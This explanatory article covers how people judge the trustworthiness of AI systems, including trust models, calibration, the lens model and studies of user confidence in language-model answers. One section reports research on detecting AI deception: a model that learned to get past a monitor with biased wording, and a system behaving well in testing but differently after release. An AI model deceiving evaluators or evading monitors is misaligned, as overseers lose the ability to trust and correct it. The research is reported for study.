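# Can People Accurately Assess Whether an AI System Is Trustworthy?

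## What does it mean to judge an AI system's trustworthiness accurately?

People now hand many decisions, or parts of them, to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A doctor consults a classifier about a mole, and a company lets software rank its job applicants. Both have to decide how much to rely on the system, but neither can directly observe whether it is trustworthy. They judge it by its past performance, its manual, their colleagues' opinions and its brand. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people make these judgments from such evidence and how often they are right.

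Roughly, a person's judgment is accurate when the AI system is as trustworthy as they think it is. A more precise definition has to specify whose requirements count and what to compare the judgment with. The comparison is harder, and for some qualities of AI systems, nobody has a reliable way to make it.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, and perceived trustworthiness is a person's belief about that property. Trust is an attitude that builds on the belief, and reliance is an act, such as accepting a system's diagnosis. Ordinary speech and much research confuse these four things.

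The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trustor (whoever is deciding whether to trust), even if the trustor cannot watch or control it. They distinguished this willingness to take a risk from actually taking one, and trust from predictability. For example, employees can predict that a boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, and for that reason they tell him nothing. In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on the trustor's general inclination to trust and on the trustor's view of the other party's ability, benevolence (whether it wants to do the trustor good) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles that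 the trustor accepts).

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied this to machines. Software has no goodwill in the ordinary sense, so they wrote instead of performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined their potential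 benefits.

Both models begin with what the trustor perceives, without explaining how that perception arises from the system's actual properties. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) set out to fill that gap. In their account, a system has an actual trustworthiness, which nobody observes directly. It leaves cues, such as an error message, an accuracy figure, a certificate or a colleague's remark. The trustor uses these cues to form a perceived trustworthiness, which matches the actual one only if the cues are relevant and available and the trustor notices and interprets them properly. If the perceived trustworthiness passes the trustor's personal threshold, the trustor is willing to be vulnerable. Whether the trustor then relies on the system depends on the stakes. Somebody may trust a system a good deal and still do the job by hand because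 a mistake would be too serious.

### Trustworthy for whom?

Schlicker and colleagues define a system's actual trustworthiness in an unusual way, as relative to each trustor. They start from system characteristics, meaning everything that one could in principle know about a system, such as its accuracy on a given data set or its training data. These characteristics are the same for everybody, but each trustor has individual standards, which one can picture as a checklist of requirements. A system's actual trustworthiness for that trustor is the checklist as it would look if filled in without error, for a particular task at a particular time. Perceived trustworthiness is the checklist as the trustor fills it in, with some boxes ticked, some crossed out and some left empty because the trustor does not know. The assessment is accurate to the extent that the two checklists agree.

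In one of their hypothetical examples, two people use a system for medical diagnosis, and both ask whether it will do better than they would alone. For a novice, 85% accuracy may be enough. An expert, who makes fewer mistakes unaided, may need 95%. If the system is right 90% of the time, the novice who considers it trustworthy and the expert who doesn't are both correct, and they don't disagree about the system itself.

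A system's performance can also vary between people who hold it to the same standard. Suppose a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, is right in 95% of cases on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both require 90% accuracy, the same classifier meets the first patient's requirement but not the second's.

Actual trustworthiness can therefore change even if the software stays the same. A program that identifies viruses gets worse at it when a virus mutates, and a system can become less trustworthy for a user who grows more skilled and needs more from it. A system also becomes more trustworthy when its users lower their standards. Schlicker and colleagues accept this, and think lowering standards may be useful for people who expect machines to be nearly perfect. But if a seller persuades customers to expect less, the product becomes more trustworthy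 only by the lower standard, and a customer who keeps the old one is no better off. A claim that a system "is trustworthy" can't be judged true or false without knowing which standard it uses.

Standards are often vague, which hides disagreement. Two managers may both want a fair hiring system, but one may mean that it should treat all applicants alike, and the other that people who contribute more should receive more. They may not notice the difference until the system satisfies only one of them. Schlicker and colleagues still expect people's standards to overlap, because they draw on a shared understanding of what trustworthy systems are like.

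Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of Trustworthiness*, argue that trustworthiness depends on observers' perceptions as well as a system's inherent capabilities. These include perceptions of how transparent the system is or how much human oversight it has. This definition may suit someone who wants to know whether the public will accept a system, but it makes it harder to ask whether people judge trustworthiness correctly. If a user's impression of transparency helps to make a system trustworthy, then even a mistaken impression makes the user partly right to consider it trustworthy, and it is hard to say what the user got wrong. Schlicker and colleagues' definition includes the trustor's requirements but not the trustor's beliefs, so the trustor can still be wrong about whether a system is trustworthy.

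### Accurate and justified assessments

A person can reason correctly from the available evidence and still reach a false conclusion. In the example of the dark-skinned patient, suppose the manual reports only an overall accuracy of 92%, from a test in which four fifths of the images showed light skin. The patient sees that the test was large and competently run, and concludes that the classifier clears the 90% mark. Nothing in the manual suggests otherwise. But the classifier was 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so the conclusion is false for this patient.

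Schlicker and colleagues call an assessment justified if the person making it appropriately used the cues that were available and that they detected, and accurate if it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. The patient's assessment is justified but inaccurate. Conversely, a buyer who chooses by brand name may happen to pick an excellent system, and so hold an accurate belief for a poor reason.

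Training might help users who weigh evidence badly, but it would not help the patient, who needs the manual to give separate figures for light and dark skin. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing such people of lacking "calibrated trust" when the cue they needed was missing. Researchers who record only whether participants ended up right cannot distinguish a careless participant from a badly informed one.

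### Calibration and discrimination

A buyer judges a system as a whole, but its users must also judge whether each output is wrong. They cannot tell from a documented 5% error rate which outputs are the wrong ones.

Calibration and discrimination measure performance on these two tasks. Calibration is agreement between a person's average confidence in a system's answers and the share of answers that are correct. A stricter version compares the two at each level of confidence. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A person can have either without the other.

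Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Anna gives every answer 90% confidence. Her average confidence equals the share of correct answers, so her calibration is perfect, but she can't tell which answers are wrong because she is equally confident in all of them. If she has time to check ten answers, she has to pick them at random and will find one error on average. Ben gives 60% confidence to each correct answer and 50% to each wrong one. His average is 59%, so he badly underrates the system. But the ten answers he trusts least are the ten errors, so he can find them all with ten checks.

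The usual statistic for discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Anna scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ben scores 1.0, the maximum.

Researchers also measure the calibration and discrimination of language models' own confidence signals. A signal can be well calibrated without reliably separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal and an error rate of 25%. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the model's least confident answers would also remove more than half of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them correct, at most 37 correct answers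 would remain, along with about two wrong ones. Semantic entropy, a well-known confidence signal based on how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, reached an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. That is well above chance but far too low for a user to discard only the errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies both measures to people, scoring their confidence in models' answers separately for calibration and discrimination.

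Which kind of accuracy matters more depends on the decision. A hospital choosing whether to buy a system needs to know roughly how often it errs. A radiologist who already has the system and can overrule it gains more from discrimination, the ability to tell its correct outputs from its errors.

Researchers use "calibration" in different ways. Lee and See used it for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability, and used "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Schlicker and colleagues point out that in later work "calibrated trust" can mean a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, a match between trust and some characteristic such as accuracy, or correct decisions to accept or reject particular outputs. A user might do well on one of these and badly on another.

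### What accuracy is measured against

If trustworthiness is relative to the trustor and nobody ever observes it, an "accurate" assessment would seem to be merely one that agrees with somebody else's. Psychologists who studied how people judge one another's personalities ran into the same difficulty. The psychologist David Funder describes how it affected their field in *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton textbook. Research on accuracy was fairly active from the 1930s to about 1955 and then lapsed until the mid-1980s, mainly because researchers could not say what would make a judgement of personality right or wrong.

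Trustors may hold an AI system to different standards, but this alone does little to make its trustworthiness a matter of opinion. Once a trustor has set a standard, whether the system meets it is a matter of fact. If the standard is that the melanoma classifier be right in 90% of cases on dark skin, its accuracy on those cases determines whether it qualifies.

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. This is the more serious problem, and how serious it is depends on the facet being judged. Correctness can be checked. A biopsy can settle whether a mole was malignant, and an answer key can settle an exam question. The check is imperfect because nobody can test a system on every case it will meet. A test on 500 random cases that finds 90% accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, and it covers only cases like those tested. But this is ordinary measurement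 uncertainty, and more testing reduces it. Fairness is harder to check because somebody must first choose what "fair" means. If it means that a hiring system rejects qualified women no more often than qualified men, one can compute whether the system meets that standard.

Integrity is much harder to judge. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who work at the AI company Google DeepMind, consider honesty, a central part of integrity. They ask how anyone could test a method for detecting strategic deception, which they define as a system systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and in their view the field did not have them.

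Whether a behaviour counts as deception depends on what produces it. A stick insect fools its predators without intending anything, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Many AI examples could be either. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing something, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Researchers often obtain deceptive behaviour by placing a model in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a part. Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model believes, so an apparent lie is better understood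 as an honest error.

Smith and colleagues do not consider the problem hopeless. Researchers can change the circumstances and check whether the system's behaviour depends on what its target believes, much as one might test a dog that whines at the door by seeing whether it stops when its owner doesn't believe it. They also consider labels taken from a model's written reasoning sound for the models of the time, though perhaps not a complete solution for later ones. The criterion for honesty therefore works only in some cases, takes a lot of work to apply, and may become less reliable as systems change.

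Funder's own answer to the objection was that, even without a perfect criterion, one can look for convergence by checking whether different judges agree about a person and whether their judgements predict what the person does. Neither test transfers easily to the integrity of an AI system. Agreement is weak evidence even among humans. In one experiment Funder describes, people watched videotapes of a stranger for between 5 and 30 minutes. With longer viewing, the correlation between different judges' ratings hardly changed (from 0.24 to 0.26), while their agreement with the stranger's self-description rose from 0.21 to 0.27. His explanation is that first impressions rest on shared stereotypes, so judges can agree and all be wrong. The same may well happen to users who all respond to the same fluent prose. A self-description, the standard of accuracy in that experiment, is not much use when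 the question is whether the system is honest.

Predicting a system's behaviour is the better test, and a good one for most purposes. It fails in the case that worries Smith and colleagues most, where a system behaves well during testing so that it can behave differently after release. An honest system and a deceptive one would then both produce a record of good behaviour.

Researchers can score people's judgements of an AI system only if they have something to compare them with, usually the correctness of the system's outputs. Findings about how well users or auditors judge AI systems are therefore mostly about how well they judge the systems' ability. Someone who is good at noticing a model's factual mistakes may be bad at noticing that it is misleading them, and a test that uses an answer key would not reveal this.

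### Measuring trust in place of trustworthiness

Even where a criterion exists, researchers do not always use it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from 2018 to 2025 at AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. Of 241 articles that contained the word "trustworthiness", 43 engaged with it closely enough to include. They found that the literature confuses measuring trust, a state of mind, with measuring trustworthiness, the qualities of a system that would warrant trust. Some papers used questionnaires to measure what participants thought, or counted how often they agreed with the system. Others used technical figures such as precision and recall to measure what the system could do. There was little theory to connect the two kinds of measurement.

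In 34 of the 43 papers, the reviewers found no explicit attempt at verification or validation, meaning no objective evidence, from examination or real use, that the system had the qualities in question. The most common method in the other nine was a survey of people's opinions. Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 papers, and reliability and safety in three each. These counts cover two conferences and one search word, and would probably differ for engineering journals, where testing is routine. They are still striking for papers about trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues add that overall trustworthiness has no ground truth, because nobody can say how much trustworthiness a given accuracy or explainability score amounts to, or how to add the two. This means that only judgements about particular facets can be scored as accurate.

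The questionnaires also have problems. Researchers most often use one that Jian and two co-authors published in 2000 for automation in general. Schlicker and colleagues observe that its items measure different things. "The system has integrity" is about trustworthiness, "I can trust the system" is about trust, and "I am familiar with the system" is about neither. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. The ratings fitted two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale running from one to the other. Averaging all twelve items into one score therefore blends two attitudes that can vary independently. Scharowski and colleagues also hold that studies which record only reliance have not measured trust.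 Definitions can confuse trust with trustworthiness too. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) cite an influential survey that describes trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended, which is a description of trust.

Confusing reliance or trust with accurate judgment can lead to misreading a study's results. Suppose participants accept 70% of a system's answers when it gives no explanations and 80% when it does. Their reliance has increased, and their trust, as measured by a questionnaire, may have increased too. Whether they judge the system any better depends on how many of the additional answers they accepted were correct, so a study needs to record this to detect an improvement.

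## What has to hold for a judgement to be accurate?

A study can measure how often people judge an AI system correctly, but explaining their errors also requires an account of how people form beliefs from scattered evidence. Psychologists developed such an account for other hidden qualities, such as intelligence and personality, long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Judging through a lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik started from perception. People infer how far away a hill is from cues such as the colour and clarity of its image, because they can't perceive the distance directly. Brunswik pictured such cues as a lens between the object and the person. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit his colleague Fritz Heider with the original idea and Brunswik with making it measurable.

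In the model, each cue has an ecological validity, which is how strongly it is associated with the hidden quality, and a utilisation, which is how strongly the person's judgment depends on it. Achievement, the model's term for accuracy, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth over many cases. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. People are most accurate when they rely on the cues with high validity and ignore the rest. They will still make mistakes, because different causes can produce the same cue. For example, a hill may look blurred because it is far away or because the air is hazy.

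In 1955 Kenneth Hammond used the model to study ten clinical psychologists, who estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. He compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median correlation of 0.47. He could also calculate how closely each feature correlated with IQ and how much weight each clinician gave it. This helps distinguish whether estimates are poor because the responses contain little information about IQ or because the clinicians interpret them badly.

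David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, published in 1995, divides the path from a trait to an accurate judgement into four steps. Suppose a new colleague is an extravert. For you to judge this correctly, the colleague has to do something extraverts do more than other people, such as talk a lot (relevance), and do it where you can see it (availability). You then have to notice it (detection) and take it as a sign of sociability rather than, say, nerves (utilisation). The model is "realistic" in that it treats the colleague's extraversion as a fact that several imperfect measures can approximate. W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up*, a summary of Funder's textbook chapter, lists four things that make accuracy more likely: a good judge, an easily judged person, an easily judged trait, and good information.

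The steps depend on one another. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2019) tested this in four large samples and found that people with a talent for judging others were more accurate when the person they judged was easy to read. Funder's model predicts this, because even a skilled judge needs cues to interpret.

### The four conditions in AI

In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues, a person judges an AI system instead of a stranger. The hidden quality is the system's actual trustworthiness for a particular trustor, and the judgement is its perceived trustworthiness. Funder's four conditions still apply, with relevance and availability depending on the system and detection and utilisation depending on the trustor.

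Suppose a father wants to know whether a symptom-checking app can assess his daughter's rash, and he starts to trust it because it speaks in a warm, natural voice. The voice fails the condition of relevance, because a developer can give any system a human-like manner, however inaccurate the system is. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which such features nevertheless increase trust. A brand's popularity is a somewhat better cue but still weak, while the system's measured performance on the task is a strong one. People's habits don't follow this ranking. When B. J. Fogg surveyed 2,500 people about how they judged websites, respondents mentioned the look of the design more often than anything else.

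Relevance also depends on what the trustor wants to know and when. A diagnostic accuracy figure does not show what happens to the daughter's photographs. A system's accuracy can change over time, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving such figures an expiry date.

Now suppose the developer trained the app almost entirely on pictures of adults. This cue would be highly relevant, but the company keeps its training data secret, so the father cannot learn it, however careful he is. Developers can make more cues available by publishing model cards, short documents on a model's purpose, data and limitations. Other cues take a long time to appear. A system that fails once in 200 cases may show no sign of its weakness for months, so Schlicker and colleagues propose showing people examples of its errors when training them to use it.

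If the company does disclose that it never tested the app on children, the disclosure may be on a page behind a small grey link. The cue is relevant and available, but the father does not detect it. Time pressure, mood and limited attention make him more likely to miss it, and so can his own priorities. A person who cares most about privacy will search the terms of service for clauses on data and may never open the page about testing.

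Noticing a cue does not necessarily change how much people trust an AI system. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 270 American Reddit users. The researchers varied whether an assistant built into Reddit displayed one function or three, and whether it gave a brief rationale. Participants who saw three functions noticed the difference and rated the assistant as more versatile. Neither change had any other reliable effect on the six judgements the researchers measured, which included the assistant's intelligence and three dimensions of trust. Participants who considered the assistant versatile tended to consider it intelligent, and those who considered it intelligent tended to trust it more. But these ratings all came from the same people at the same time, so the influence could run in any direction. It is also unclear whether participants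 should have responded more strongly, since a longer list of functions is weak evidence of integrity.

Utilisation fails when someone notices a good cue and gives it the wrong weight. Say the father has a better app, which was right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases involving children. He tries it on five rashes whose causes he already knows, and it gets two wrong, so its accuracy in his own experience is 60%. Adding his five cases to the test gives 9,503 correct out of 10,005, which still rounds to 95%. If his daughter resembles the children in the test, the two errors should hardly affect his opinion, but they probably will. According to the research that Schlicker and colleagues review, lay people's perceptions depend more on a handful of personal experiences than on large-scale tests, and early errors count for more than later ones.

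This is not always a mistake. If the daughter has a rare skin condition that the test didn't include, five cases from her own skin may be more relevant than 10,000 from other children's. To weigh the two sources properly, the father has to know whom the company tested, which is again a problem of availability.

### The lens model equation

In a set of papers from 1964, psychologists turned the lens model into an equation that divides accuracy into separate parts. It needs many judgments. Suppose a buyer for a hospital group rates 50 diagnostic systems, and trials later establish how well each one works. Each system then has a rating, Yₛ, and a trial result, Yₑ. Linear regression can predict both numbers from the same list of cues by finding the weights that fit best. One set of weights describes how the cues go with actual performance, and the other describes how the buyer uses them. The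 equation is

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

| Symbol | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Achievement | Correlation between the buyer's ratings and the trial results |
| Rₑ | Environmental predictability | Correlation between the trial results and the best linear prediction of them from the cues |
| Rₛ | Consistency | Correlation between the ratings and the best linear prediction of them from the same cues |
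| G | Matching | Correlation between the two sets of predictions, which is high if the buyer weights the cues as the world does |
| C | Residual term | Correlation between the parts of the results and of the ratings that the two regressions leave unexplained |

The derivation starts by scaling the ratings and the results to a variance of 1 and splitting each into its predicted part and its residual. The predicted part of the results then has variance Rₑ², and the residual has variance 1 − Rₑ². For the ratings, these variances are Rₛ² and 1 − Rₛ². Regression residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, so the residual on one side is uncorrelated with the prediction on the other. The two predictions therefore contribute G·Rₑ·Rₛ to the overall correlation, and the two residuals contribute the rest.

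For example, the buyer might have two uncorrelated cues, a score on an independent test and the polish of the interface. Only the test score correlates with actual performance, at 0.8, so Rₑ is 0.8. The buyer weights the cues fairly consistently, with an Rₛ of 0.9, but gives polish about 1.7 times as much weight as the test score, which makes G 0.5. If C is zero, achievement is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

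The hospital group would improve most by correcting its weights, which alone would raise achievement to 0.72. Perfect consistency alone would raise it to only 0.40, and a test that predicted performance perfectly would raise it to only 0.45. Both together would raise it to 0.50. None of the factors can exceed 1, so when C is zero, achievement can't exceed the smallest factor. A buyer will therefore do badly if the available cues are nearly worthless, even with perfect judgment, or if the cues are excellent but the buyer looks at the wrong ones.

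The numbers do not correspond one to one with Funder's four conditions. Environmental predictability reflects relevance and availability together. If the vendors withheld the test scores, the buyer would have only the polish of the interface, which predicts nothing here, and Rₑ would fall to zero. Matching reflects detection and utilisation. The equation cannot distinguish a buyer who never notices the test score from one who reads and dismisses it, because both give it no weight. Researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the eye-tracking that Schlicker and colleagues recommend. Consistency mostly reflects utilisation, although it also falls if the buyer notices the score only on some days.

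The four conditions still hold when the residual term, C, raises achievement. Suppose the buyer also telephones colleagues at other hospitals, who know which systems fail in practice, and the researchers have left these calls off their list of cues. C will then be positive, because the buyer has found another relevant cue and used it well. With the numbers above, a C of 0.5 would add 0.13 and bring achievement to 0.49. C can also be positive when the buyer correctly uses cues in a way that a linear formula does not capture.

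Achievement is a correlation, so a buyer who rates every system 20 points too high gets the same score as one whose ratings are exact. It is therefore closer to discrimination than to calibration, and a high score does not mean that the buyer knows how good any system is. The equation also requires a measured criterion, so it is of little use when people are judging a system's honesty, which is hard to measure. Researchers cannot apply it to a person's single assessment of one chatbot, though they could apply it to that person's judgments of a few hundred of the chatbot's answers.

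Psychologists have calculated these quantities for a wide range of tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, environmental predictability 0.79 and C 0.05. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, because managers and doctors often get little feedback at work. Average achievement across their 49 tasks was lower, at 0.39, or 0.45 after corrections for measurement error and other flaws in study design. It ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business, and experts did no better overall than students. These studies covered judgements of things such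 as patients, companies and the weather, so the averages can't be used to predict how well people judge AI.

Some of the patterns may still carry over to AI systems. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. A company that adds ten pages to its documentation may therefore make its system more predictable but also make it harder for readers to weight the information properly. Matching and consistency were practically unrelated to environmental predictability, so people used their cues about as well in noisy environments as in orderly ones, but noise still reduced their accuracy. In studies of learning, the most helpful feedback was information about the task, such as how strongly each cue is related to the outcome. For an AI system, this might mean telling users which signs tend to accompany its errors, as well as whether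 each answer was right.

### Choosing good cues

A system's designers decide which cues most users see. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, set out how to choose them. They call a cue warranted if it is relevant, it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgments, and its maker uses it truthfully. A cue is relevant if it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind the model or the soundness of the way the model works.

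Relevant evidence can come from outside the model. Liao and Sundar accept other users' reviews, audit records and regulators' findings if they support a conclusion about the model. They are more worried about prominent but irrelevant cues, such as an attractive design. Designers cannot simply remove these cues, because every interface has an appearance. But they can make the cues less conspicuous while users are forming their first opinion, or point out that the design came from a template.

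Researchers can test the calibration condition by showing a cue to people who use a strong model and to people who use a weak one, then checking whether the first group trusts its model more. If both groups show equal trust, the cue has failed, even if every statement in it is correct. Such experiments are expensive and their results may not generalise, so Liao and Sundar suggest a shortcut. They propose that a cue is more likely to work if its users are able and motivated to examine it carefully, or if it does not trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. Many people, for example, take a system's agreement with their own view as a sign that it is good. This is reasonable for a dermatologist looking at a mole but much less so for a patient, so whether a cue works can depend on who sees it.

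Designers can make use of some of the rules of thumb people rely on. For example, people tend to anchor on their first encounter with a system, so Liao and Sundar advise designers to present its performance figures when users are first learning to use it. This might also keep users from giving too much weight to an early error, though Liao and Sundar do not test whether it does.

Truthfulness is the hardest condition to check from outside, since it concerns the maker's intentions. Liao and Sundar instead consider how hard a cue is to produce. They draw on signalling theory from evolutionary psychology, in which a signal is reliable if it takes resources that a sender without the advertised quality could not spare. A good audit record or an endorsement takes time and effort to obtain, whereas almost any maker can put an accuracy figure on a screen. They recommend that the industry favour cues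 that are hard to produce, but concede that this could shut out small companies.

However, an expensive cue is hard to fake only if it costs more for a company with a bad system than for one with a good system. Suppose customers' trust is worth $10 million to either company. If a handsome set of documents costs each of them $1 million, both will pay for it, and customers will learn nothing from it. An independent test might cost the company with the good system $1 million, while the other would have to spend $20 million repairing its system before it could pass. Only the company with the good system will take the test, so customers can learn something from a pass. Liao and Sundar's examples of expensive cues include certification, comprehensive documentation and features for customising a system, but a rich company with a poor model could buy the last two. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that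 policy needs a much more nuanced account of how expense relates to resources and gains.

How easily a cue can be faked also affects its relevance. If only the makers of accurate systems could give them a natural-sounding voice, the voice would be good evidence of accuracy. It stops being evidence once any maker can do this, and users who learned to rely on it may take a while to notice. This is one reason Mehrotra and colleagues want those who supply cues to explain why each one warrants trust.

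### Interviews about a virtual doctor

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model started as theory. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues made a first attempt to compare it with people's accounts of a real encounter in *Trustworthy enough?* (2025). They had 65 participants use a virtual doctor driven by a large language model and spoke to them about it in 51 interviews, some with more than one person. Some participants did not trust the virtual doctor at all, others trusted it completely, and many trusted it on certain conditions.

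Part of the variation came from participants' benchmarks, meaning what they compared the virtual doctor with. Someone who compares it with an experienced family doctor will expect more of it than someone whose alternative is an internet search. The interviewers also found that people relied on naive theories, which are lay beliefs about how such a system works. If one person believes that a language model looks up each answer in a medical textbook and another believes that it guesses, they may draw opposite conclusions from the same confident reply. Participants also differed in their individual standards, in how they weighed risks against benefits, and in how they looked for and used cues. They also cared whether third parties had helped develop and test the system.

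All of this fits the lens model, and the naive theories add some detail to its concept of utilisation. But the interviews cover only the person's side of the model, so they cannot establish whether anyone judged the virtual doctor accurately. That would require comparing an independent measure of how well it diagnosed with what each participant required of it.

The interviews may also be unreliable on the side they do cover. Schlicker and colleagues warned, when they set out the model, that people may be unaware of the cues they have used. A participant who credits the quality of the medical questions may have been persuaded by the friendly tone. An interviewer cannot tell, but an experimenter can change the tone, keep the questions the same, and see whether the judgement changes.

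### Untested parts of the model

Schlicker and colleagues introduced the model without collecting data, and they write that each of its concepts "requires empirical evaluation". Earlier research supports several individual links, such as the effect of early errors on perceived trustworthiness, but gives much less support to the claim that the four conditions jointly determine how accurately people judge AI. Later studies have used the model mainly as a framework. For example, *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) uses the model's reasoning about cues to compare how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) uses it as a guide to how investors come to trust automated financial advice.

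Individual standards are among the hardest parts of the model to test. The model defines accuracy relative to what each trustor requires, so researchers have to find out what that is. Many people cannot say what they require, or discover it only after the system disappoints them. If researchers ask after participants have judged the system, participants may adjust their standards to fit their verdict. Asking beforehand avoids this, but it may prompt participants to look for cues they would otherwise have ignored.

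How people combine cues is also unsettled. The lens model equation adds up weighted cues, but Schlicker and colleagues expect a nonlinear process in which a single cue, or the order of the cues, can change the whole judgment. For example, a user might accept any number of small faults and then abandon a system over one invented reference. A linear formula would describe that user badly and make part of a consistent rule look like inconsistency. Even a formula that fitted well would not show the mental steps, because, as *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* observes, the regression version of the lens model describes the outcome of judgment, not the process. The model's account of how assessments pass from one person to another needs separate testing.

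Researchers could test the four conditions directly for ability, where a criterion exists. They could use systems with known error rates and vary three things independently: whether the interface includes a test result that predicts those errors, whether the result is on the main screen or behind a link, and whether participants get help interpreting it. If the model is right, moving the result to the main screen will make people's judgments more accurate when the result is informative and they know how to read it. When the result is uninformative, moving it should not improve their judgments and may make them worse.

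## How accurately do users judge the systems they use?

Most studies that measure the accuracy of users' judgements concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use exam or trivia questions. Fewer cover whole tasks or people who use a system for their own purposes.

### Confidence in single answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers school subjects through professional exams, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. The models also wrote an explanation of each answer.

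In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence. Most had no specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely mainly on the wording.

| Model | Questions | Correct answers | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
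| GPT-3.5 | 350 multiple-choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 350 multiple-choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 336 trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The discrimination gap is the difference between the models' and participants' AUC, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for participants' confidence. The models' internal probabilities contained information about likely errors, but their explanations conveyed little of it to participants.

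Steyvers and colleagues also found a calibration gap. When they compared confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, the mismatch was much larger for the participants than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants were mainly overconfident. The choice of questions may explain some of this, because the researchers sampled evenly across the models' levels of confidence and so included many questions that were hard for the models. Someone who knew how often GPT-3.5 is right on ordinary questions would still have been overconfident about this set.

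A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed, with three levels of each. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and a degree of certainty. People had more confidence in longer explanations, but these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, which is no real difference. In the terms of the lens model, people used length as a cue although it had practically no validity.

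People also gave much lower ratings to an answer when the model wrote that it was not sure. In the experiment, this wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording did match. They kept only the ratings in which an unsure explanation accompanied a low-confidence answer or a sure explanation accompanied a high-confidence answer. In those ratings, both gaps were narrower for all three models.

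However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They were better than before at recognising doubtful answers but did not know enough to replace them. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, users can look up an answer they doubt, so being better at spotting doubtful answers may be more useful than these results suggest.

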